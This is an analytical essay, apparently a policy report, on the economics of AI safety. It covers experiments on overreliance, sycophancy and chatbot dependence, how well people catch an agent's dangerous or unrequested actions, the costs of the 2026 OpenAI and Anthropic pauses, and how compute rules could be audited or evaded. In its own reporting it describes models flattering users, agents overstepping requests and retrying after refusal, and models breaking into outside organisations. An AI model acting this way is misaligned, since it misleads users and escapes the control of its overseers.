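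The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by how widely individual scores vary. Across 420 papers, people with AI scored 0.53 higher than people without it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people working alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI scored 0.35 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone. In their 2024 analysis, that gap was 0.23.

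Suppose a doctor correctly diagnoses 70 patients in 100, an AI 90, and the doctor using the AI 84. The AI helps the doctor diagnose 14 more patients correctly, but the AI alone would have diagnosed six more than the two did together.

Supporters of interface research can blame the lost six on bad design, while opponents can answer that the hospital should let the AI decide. In the pooled results, pairs did better when the person and the AI took different parts of the job, which gives supporters some evidence. But the comparison is between separate experiments that differed in many other ways, so the division of labour may not be the cause. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked only 30 papers at each stage of their agents' work, though a second AI system checked more.

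### Designs that make people think first

A more direct approach is to stop people from accepting advice too quickly. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, designs that interrupt people before they can simply agree with the AI. One design made people wait for the AI's suggestion, which gave them time to form their own view. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement for it. The researchers simulated the AI and set it to identify the right ingredient 75% of the time.

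When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion with an ordinary explanation followed it to the wrong ingredient 64% of the time. The forcing designs reduced that to 48% and raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People without any AI got 49% of the same questions right, so even with the forcing designs, people who got bad advice did much worse than people who got none.

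Across all the questions, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. With forcing, they did much better on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, but the averages imply that they did worse where it was right, falling from about 72% to 67%. Forcing is therefore most useful where following bad advice does much more damage than ignoring good advice.

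People also found the forcing designs more complex. Across the experiment, those who trusted the AI more and were more eager to keep using it did worse when its advice was wrong. A company that chose a design by asking users which they preferred could easily pick the one that misleads them more.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reviews several. In a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, none of three forcing designs made them less biased by the AI's recommendations. In another five studies, with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

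Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing with generative AI. They showed 214 people the AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

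People who looked for assumptions missed fewer errors than people who considered changes, but not reliably fewer than people who answered no questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, looking for assumptions was linked to less accurate feedback than answering no questions. Participants found answering both sets of questions most helpful, although it brought no clear improvement. So this experiment gives a company little reason to add such questions to a writing tool.

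### Flattery that a new label doesn't fix

In all these experiments, better design had to help people cope with a model's mistakes. Sycophancy is harder to fix from outside the model because the flattery is in the advice itself. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

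Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a model that either took their side or didn't. On a seven-point scale, those with the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply. Flattery had larger effects in these experiments, making people 21% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship.

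Two of the experiments also tested changes that a product team could make quickly. In one, a cold, machine-like tone did no less damage than a warm one. In the other, the researchers told some people that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less, but flattery affected their judgement just as much. An AI label or a colder tone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

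Companies will have to change what the model says, and this has a commercial cost. People rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the model again. OpenAI's GPT-4o update shows that training on such preferences can make a model more flattering. Measuring how the flattery affects people still requires experiments with them.

The experiments compared flattery with disapproval. They had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry. They also mostly measured what people intended to do after a single exchange, and some might have apologised later anyway.

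### Four weeks with a chatbot

Loneliness and emotional dependence take longer to study. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment run jointly by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o in ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

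The designs made little difference. For the same amount of use, people with the engaging voice ended up 0.11 points less dependent on the chatbot than people using text on a 1-to-5 scale, about a seventh of the normal variation between participants. People using either voice were also slightly less lonely than those using text. These advantages faded among people who used the chatbot longer each day, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text.

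Comparing people at the same level of use may make the engaging voice look safer than it is, because the voice itself affected how much they talked. Its users averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text users. If a design makes people talk longer, and talking longer makes them more dependent, this comparison leaves out part of the harm.

It is unclear whether long conversations make people more dependent. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end of the trial and saw less of other people, but they had chosen how much to talk to it, and loneliness may have led them to do so. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the small overall falls in loneliness and socialising might have come from the season or the holidays.

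*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers asked 183 people either to chat daily with an AI companion or, as a comparison, to play word games for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is evidence against the idea that AI companions are naturally addictive, though three weeks of chatting on a researcher's instructions may have little in common with a relationship someone seeks out.

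The same review describes a much clearer case of harmful design. An audit of six major companion apps found that five used manipulative messages when users said goodbye, such as ones meant to make them feel guilty or afraid of missing something. These messages significantly increased engagement. A company could remove them without waiting for a better model, but people would spend less time in its app.

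### Who catches a dangerous command

People who supervise AI agents face a different problem, since most of what they approve is harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes in full the experiment behind the company's finding that people let most dangerous commands through. The 1,053 paid testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers refused it. The automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands.

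Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is strong evidence that asking more often makes each request less useful.

Human reviewers caught only six commands that the automated check had missed, so using both would have stopped 943 instead of 937. This counts against the common advice to keep a person in the loop as a backup, at least when the person's job is to answer a stream of small requests.

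Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't risking their own code or money. In real use, Anthropic found serious harm that users hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. But it looked only at sessions that its safety system had flagged, and users chose their own mode, so the mode may not explain the difference. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for important changes to live systems.

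The safer design was also more convenient because it interrupted people less, so safety and speed don't always conflict. Business customers who used the automated check completed about 25% more code changes, although this may be partly because the keenest programmers adopted it first.

The approval requests themselves are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request lacked information the user needed. For instance, someone who allows an agent to run a setup script sees the script's name but not what its code will do.

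Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested plainer language and different ways of asking for permission. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Some participants were asked to approve each action individually. For others, an AI model let safe actions through and referred the rest to them. The remaining participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

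| | Approve each action | AI refers risky actions | User sets rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Seconds spent, including setup | 142 | 120 | 129 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Setting rules gave the weakest protection. Participants who set rules chose "ask" for 81% of them, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. They felt as much in control as the other participants. Yan added people to the rules group late in the study without random assignment, but the result was similar when they were excluded.

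The AI model referred all seven unrequested actions to users, who approved nearly half of them. Its warnings would have been much more useful if it had blocked the actions itself, as Anthropic's check does. But some approvals were reasonable. Most participants were happy for the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, and blocking the call would have annoyed them for no benefit.

Yan's participants stopped 60% of unrequested actions when asked to approve each action, while Anthropic's testers caught 14% of dangerous commands. The difference could be because the actions in Yan's study were easier to understand, because more than a third of them were unrequested, or because the session lasted minutes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how programmers work with agents, proposes testing whether people review more closely when a request previews its effects, and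 less closely as requests pile up. It also suggests checkpoints that let people undo an agent's mistakes, so that safety doesn't depend on catching every mistake beforehand.

One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, but it then tried another approach, and the person couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had meant to set. A clearer screen might show what the agent is now trying to do, but whether it stops pursuing a forbidden goal depends on the model and the software that controls it.

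### What a company can test before release

How long a harm takes to appear largely determines whether a company can look for it before release.

| Harm | Study | Time with each participant |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an agent's unrequested actions | Yan | About 11 minutes |
| Accepting wrong advice | Buçinca and colleagues | About 15 minutes |
| Becoming surer of being right after flattery | Cheng and colleagues | One reply or conversation |
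| Emotional dependence | Fang and colleagues | Four weeks |
| Lower well-being among users of AI companions | *Living with AI Companions* | About a year |

The shorter tests are cheap. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new approval screen doubles the share of dangerous commands that people catch, from 14% to 28%. With about 130 people using the old screen and 130 using the new one, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Paying each participant $10, as Yan did, would cost $2,600. Professional programmers would cost more, but the test would still cost very little compared with training a model. It's hard to see why a company should release an agent to millions of people without running such a test.

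The failures support this case even more strongly than the successes. Rules that users write themselves and questions about an AI's plan are both sensible, and a company might well have released either as a safety feature. Only an experiment that counted what got through could expose the weakness of the rules, because users felt in control while the assistant overstepped, and their opinions wouldn't have revealed the problem.

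Harms that develop slowly are harder to test by experiment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and followed up about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with others. But only 439 people answered the second survey, and the study did not assign anyone to use a companion, so the unhappiness may have preceded the use. A randomised trial of the same length would be better evidence of whether companions cause harm, but few people would agree to take up or give up a companion for a year.

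Companies could help by combining experiments with their own usage records. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that usage data cover many people but don't show whether they are learning, while experiments measure learning in only a few. With users' consent, a company could offer a randomly chosen group a tutor-like design and test their unaided skills months later. It could run this experiment only once the product is in use.

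Waiting a year before every release would also make little sense, because the model might be out of date by then. Research on design seems to age more slowly. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in both of their reviews, although the newer one covered almost entirely different studies and a different kind of AI. A company can therefore study people using this year's model and apply much of what it learns to the next. It would still have to repeat the short tests, since a new model may make different mistakes or describe its work less clearly.

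The experiments support running quick tests before release and long studies while people use the product, provided the company is prepared to change the product in response to the results. They don't support putting interface research ahead of safety research. The largest improvement in supervising agents came from an automated check. Fixing flattery requires changing what the model says, which is another reason to involve interface researchers before training ends.

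## What slowing down has cost so far

A company can test an approval screen in days, but holding back a model takes weeks or months, which rivals can use to catch up. Before the summer of 2026 there were only a few small examples of the effects of holding back. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the new technology was. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime and became the best-known name in AI. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Amodei was closing a large investment round, but he gave them almost a week for tests, and they found the model less capable than they had feared. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on a Bloomberg report, says he found the decision painful.

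Neither delay held Anthropic back for long. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that by May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Losing half a year didn't ruin the company, though it might have grown faster without the delays.

### OpenAI stops some of its training

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety policy. A model at that level can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had admitted that some of its other models had broken into Hugging Face.

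According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company had taken another step besides the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the hold on its largest run. Straight after the break-in, it stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided job by job what could resume. Many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research given priority. OpenAI wrote that the measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Forkast quoted OpenAI's head of alignment, Mia Glaese, as saying the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

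The extra 20% of compute for monitoring is also a cost, but The Next Web notes that OpenAI didn't say how much of its work it monitors. If the monitored work uses a tenth of the company's compute, monitoring adds 2% to its total needs. If it uses half, monitoring adds 10%. OpenAI is paying for this instead of charging customers, although it doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030.

Altman said in August that new models would still come out soon and that the pause would affect later ones. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. By November a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was publicly available. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the original release date was unclear, so it's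 hard to say how many weeks OpenAI lost. The cost is also hard to judge from revenue, because OpenAI was already growing much more slowly than Anthropic before the pause and could keep selling its existing models throughout.

Much of this cost came from the accident rather than from caution. OpenAI was adding barriers and monitors its laboratory had lacked, and a company that already had them would have had less reason to stop. That August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

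Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some work too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. The two leaders slowed down at roughly the same time, so neither pause shows what happens to a company that slows down alone. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the employees' July letter for both pauses.

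According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. This fits the argument that rivals will press ahead when a company pauses. But Google must have started work on those models well before they came out, and it might have launched them on the same dates even if nobody had paused.

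A pause may also help a company keep its staff. OpenAI had recently lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and other senior safety people. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without the pause.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay of its next model is a better test of voluntary restraint, because Amodei says no incident caused it. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of building the model, from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker adds that Anthropic has put general releases of new frontier models on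 hold until it gets better at spotting misuse. The delay can't have cost much yet, since customers would not have had the next model for months anyway.

Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, nobody may use the model for research on its successors, except for safety work. The aim is to give people time to study each model before it speeds up development of the next.

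Waiting delays research only slightly because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose they work at 1.8 times their unaided speed with the old model and 2 times with the new one. Over a 14-day wait, they would lose the equivalent of 2.8 days of unaided work, which they could make up in about a day and a half with the new model. A 90-day wait would take nine days to make up. If the new model were a much bigger improvement, waiting would delay research more, but there would also be more to check.

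Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days for any model much more capable than those before it. That could change how AI development works, because models now follow each other so quickly. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* At that rate, a model that had to wait 90 days would start helping with development only after one or two of its successors were finished, though not all three models would necessarily have been capable enough for the law to apply. Anthropic's own measures are easier to undo than a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* says that Amodei presents them as experiments, not permanent commitments.

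Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day Amodei announced the delay, and Fortune reported that by 4 December they were about 45% above the price in the company's first share sale. A few days of trading in a volatile market aren't enough to show what investors thought of the delay itself. Some may have been pleased that the same essay proposed rules that could slow Anthropic's rivals, a reason the company's critics would recognise.

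### Twice the old pace

Less than four weeks before the delay, METR published evidence that Anthropic had been speeding up. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They studied test scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI in research, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

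The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, so the company now makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the old rate |
|---|---|
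| Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The true figure could be lower for several reasons. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster on these than on others. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make its later progress look more impressive. METR gave little weight to polls in which staff said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, because the staff had answered with little thought and because making each employee 12 times as productive doesn't make a company progress 12 times as fast.

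METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of it, mostly by assisting human researchers, but stresses how uncertain this is. It saw no sign of an obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about that either, because its view of the obstacles changed several times during the work.

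Epoch AI found that progress across the whole field had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. So the doubling of Anthropic's pace doesn't mean that it is pulling away from its rivals.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The full report ran to about 100 pages, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had cut material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating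 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That worry is sensible for someone who fears a race, but a company weeks from selling shares would also want to keep such details secret for commercial reasons.

Through its access, METR still learned something the public would not otherwise have known. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research a great deal but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a private version, also read by METR, in which Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. That is only slightly below two, but Anthropic's public wording made the gap sound larger. In its *Review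 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The six-week delay has postponed only one stage of one model. Even if Anthropic stopped all capability research for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year at the doubled pace would bring about 1.8 years of progress at the old rate. At METR's low figure of 1.3 times the old pace, they would bring about 1.15 years of progress. Either way, the company would still advance faster over the year than it did before October 2025.

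### Does caution sell?

Restraint might pay for itself if customers preferred careful suppliers. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store charts in the days after Anthropic refused demands from the Pentagon, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which cites Axios. But those consumers were rewarding a stand against the military, and most had nothing to lose by downloading an app. A bank choosing a model for its software also has to consider price and performance. Contracts won or lost because of a company's safety record would be much better evidence, but businesses seldom explain such choices in public.

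Amodei says that customers sometimes respond to responsible practices the way job candidates do, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Both can be true, but if safety sold very well, those choices wouldn't have cost revenue. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short run, and sometimes doesn't.

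Careless companies don't seem to have suffered much either. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations, and in November it completed the largest initial share sale on record, raising $81 billion. Google admitted in September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, and it began launching its new models in October. OpenAI's clearest loss was the disruption to its own research. These incidents did little damage to outsiders, and customers might react very differently to a serious one. For now, though, fear of losing business seems to give companies little reason to prevent accidents that mostly harm other people.

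### How long a leader can wait

Amodei put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, while Sacks put it at six to nine months in June. Both estimates are judgements by men with positions to defend. Test scores can't settle the question, because companies don't release some of their best models. Infobae reports, for example, that Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model put the company's acceleration at 1.7, and that METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Comparing public models could therefore understate the American lead, or overstate it if Chinese companies are holding back more.

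A lead measured in months is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present level, so the leader can stop for at most that long before the follower catches up. If the leader slows to half speed instead, catching up takes twice as long.

A company that is behind can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. People dispute how much of China's progress comes from distilling American models. If some of it does, Chinese companies would slow down when American ones stopped releasing better models to copy. The last row of the table assumes, purely for illustration, that they would lose a third of their speed.

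| What the leader does | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops completely | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Continues at half the follower's speed | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Stops completely, and the follower loses a third of its speed | 4.5 months | 9 months | 18 months |

The three-month column is closer to one American company's lead over its domestic rivals. A six-week stop would use up half of that lead, so a company that slows down alone has to worry about other American companies long before it has to worry about China. A rule that slowed all the American companies together would remove the domestic concern and leave the longer limits set by their lead over China.

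Mowshowitz thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if it is measured by how soon China could push the frontier forward itself instead of just reaching it. If so, a rival might catch up with a leader that stopped for six months, but not get far ahead.

No company in 2026 stopped long enough to test these limits, and they could shrink. If AI doubled the speed of a follower's research, as it may have done for Anthropic, the follower would close a nine-month gap in four and a half months. A leader that planned to use its lead for safety work would then have half as much time.

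## Rules on the share of resources that goes to safety

A rule could set a minimum share of compute for safety research or cap the share for capability research. Unlike Anthropic's six-week delay, which was a single decision, it would affect how a company uses its chips every week. Nobody could hold OpenAI to its pledge of a fifth of its compute for safety research, partly because the company never made clear what total the fifth was based on or which work counted. A law would have to define both and give somebody a way to check compliance.

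### From chip logs to a public figure

The most detailed scheme for checking compliance comes from Dean and Larsen, who published it in a hurry in November 2026 and wrote that they weren't very confident in any one detail. The first of its four steps is to log every job that runs on the company's chips. Each entry gives the kind of work, the person or account responsible, the type of chip and the number of chip-hours used. One training job in their example uses 96,000 chip-hours on a recent type of Nvidia chip. A research entry also lists the code and data, any agents the job started, and the agent, if any, that started the job. Those links matter at a company like Anthropic, where tens of thousands of agents work at once and can launch their own jobs.

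The company then converts all the chip hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100, because newer chips do more per hour. AI classifiers and human staff separate capability work from everything else, and the company estimates how much compute stood idle. Capability work includes anything that improves capability, as well as customer use that the company later trains on. According to Business Today, Anthropic sees a risk in having AI systems evaluate work done by AI, and this classification would involve doing so on a large scale.

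The company then publishes a report, perhaps every two weeks, with its figures, its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes about 30 projects that it classed as something other than capability research, picked at random so that projects using more compute are more likely to appear. If a tenth of the compute in that category actually went to capability research, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 was such a project. If a fiftieth did, the chance would be 45% in one report and 97% over six reports, or about three months. These calculations assume that the company describes its projects honestly and that readers can recognise capability research.

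Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure. Anthropic similarly plans to have its outside evaluators monitor figures such as compute allocation. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, a California law, then quickly move them to financial accounts or another channel with serious penalties for false figures. They expect chief executives and boards who have to vouch for the numbers to check their own staff more carefully.

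The scheme still depends on records that the company keeps about itself. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that even a high-end chip like the H100 has no sealed log, and that whoever controls the machine can reset or forge its counters. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, however, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that outsiders can verify now or soon. The amount is easier to verify because an inspector can count chips, whereas checking what the chips were doing requires the logs.

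### One company, three safety shares

Dean and Larsen give two versions of a sample disclosure for an imaginary company. In the second, the company has moved most of its capability compute elsewhere.

| Use of compute | Sample company | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
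| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The sample company could truthfully report that safety gets 4%, 6% or 8%. Its safety research, not counting safeguards, takes 4% of all compute, or about 6% of research compute, the base Anthropic used for its 6% figure. If the company includes safeguards, it can claim 8% of all compute. A law that required "15% for safety" without naming the base would let the company choose. Out of every 100 units of its total compute, the company would need to give safety 11 more to reach 15% of all compute, about six more to reach 15% of research compute, or seven more to reach 15% of all compute with safeguards included.

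Even the 4% may be too high, because "other research" includes anything with little effect on capability. A study of how AI affects wages would count, though it isn't safety research.

Dean and Larsen hope for an audit error of about 6%, but their summary also doesn't specify what that is a percentage of. If it is 6% of all compute, the error is six units, which exceeds the sample company's safety research. If it is 6% of the capability figure, the error is about four units, as much as the company's entire allocation for other research. An auditor could confirm a modest rise in safety research only if the error were 6% of the safety figure, or a quarter of a unit.

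### A minimum for safety or a cap on capability

An error of six percentage points does much less damage to a cap on capability research than to a minimum for safety. A company that reports 15% for safety might really be giving it 9%, which would defeat the purpose of the minimum. If the company reported 20% for capability but really used 26%, it would also break the rule, but it would still be far below the 66% it started with. Auditors could therefore enforce a deep cap with methods too imprecise to enforce a minimum.

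A cap also slows a company much more. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If the sample company's compute also grows fourfold a year, it will take about seven weeks to make up for moving 11 units from capability to safety. It will take about 13 months to make up for a cap that cuts capability from 66 units to 15.

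Dean and Larsen similarly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability driven by AI improving itself, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use it to prepare a more durable policy. The cap sets capability research back only once. After that, the research grows as fast as the company's total compute unless the government keeps lowering the cap.

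A 13-month setback is longer than the American lead over China, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts at six to seven months. The article still concludes that limits on compute would probably erase only part of the lead. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect. Chinese companies also benefit from following American ones closely, and the article estimates that they would otherwise be 13 to 14 months behind. The conclusion depends heavily on how much Chinese companies would slow down if they had less to follow.

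### Work that serves both ends

Setting safety's share in advance has greater drawbacks when some safety work also advances capability, as Gan found. This mixed work also makes the share easy to inflate. Suppose 10 of the sample company's 64 capability units go to mixed work. If the rule splits them equally between safety and capability, the safety share rises from 4% to 9%. If the rule counts them all as safety, the share rises to 14%, just below a 15% minimum.

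Dean and Larsen's strict definition prevents this, but it could discourage some of the most useful safety work. Under a tight cap, a safety method that also improves the product has to compete with pure capability research for the same limited resources, and the company may earn more from the capability research.

Dean and Larsen don't think the exact boundary matters much, as long as a company can't use its other research to make large gains in capability. That is reasonable for a cap, because moving a few units across the boundary hardly changes a total of 66, but it could double or triple a safety share of 4%.

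Dean and Larsen list seven ways to defeat their scheme, and two worry them most. One is misclassification. If safety projects get chips more easily, a team that needs chips will describe its project as safety work, and may well believe it. They want the company to state explicitly in each report that it isn't doing this, which means executives would have to ask before they signed.

Their other main worry is compute from outside the company. A developer could pay a contractor to produce training data on rented chips, and those hours would never enter the developer's log. A friendly firm could also do capability research through one of the customer accounts for which the developer has agreed to keep no transcripts, and the log would show that work as customer service.

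However, the owner of a rented chip knows who rented it, and the US government has started to use that fact. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a rule of 16 November 2026 on data centres abroad that give Chinese companies more compute than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Anyone who supplies chips to such a data centre needs a licence, and officials treat a data centre that won't answer questions about its customers as a possible violator. Lawmakers could ask cloud companies similar questions about AI developers and their contractors. But the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, and ChinaTalk isn't sure the government will enforce it.

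Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human suggests instead starting from a model's output and counting every computation that could have changed it. This would include computation on the contractor's chips and any safety experiment that influenced how the company trained the model. The method can therefore measure the compute behind a model, but it can't separate safety from capability.

### Chips, money or staff

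At its recent rate, Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute, so 1% costs about $400 million. That would pay 400 researchers $1 million each, more than three times the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found there. A rule on compute could force a company to give its safety team chips it can't use, when the team needs people. It would also reward waste, because a team could use up its quota by running the same experiment ten times.

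A company could easily satisfy a rule on staff by changing job titles, and the rule would miss most of the work if one researcher directs hundreds of AI agents. A rule on money would cover both chips and salaries and let the company decide how to divide spending between them. Auditors already examine company accounts, but they would have to decide how to value pay in shares and what a company that owns its chips should charge its safety team for using them. Money looks like the best measure for a minimum safety share, and compute looks best for a cap on capability research, which needs chips.

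In Dean and Larsen's scheme, interface research counts as "other research" if it doesn't make the model more capable. If it used 1% of the compute in that category, there would be only a 26% chance that a report's 30 projects included any interface research. A company could also meet a joint minimum for safety and interface research by giving all the required chips to safety research, so interface research would need its own minimum.

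That minimum could be a tiny share of a company's spending. A tenth of 1% of Anthropic's yearly compute spending is $40 million, enough to pay the participants in about 15,000 experiments like the $2,600 test of an approval screen. Excluding design work that only makes a product more popular is harder, but an auditor could do it by reading the study plans to see what each study measures.

### Tax credits and public funding

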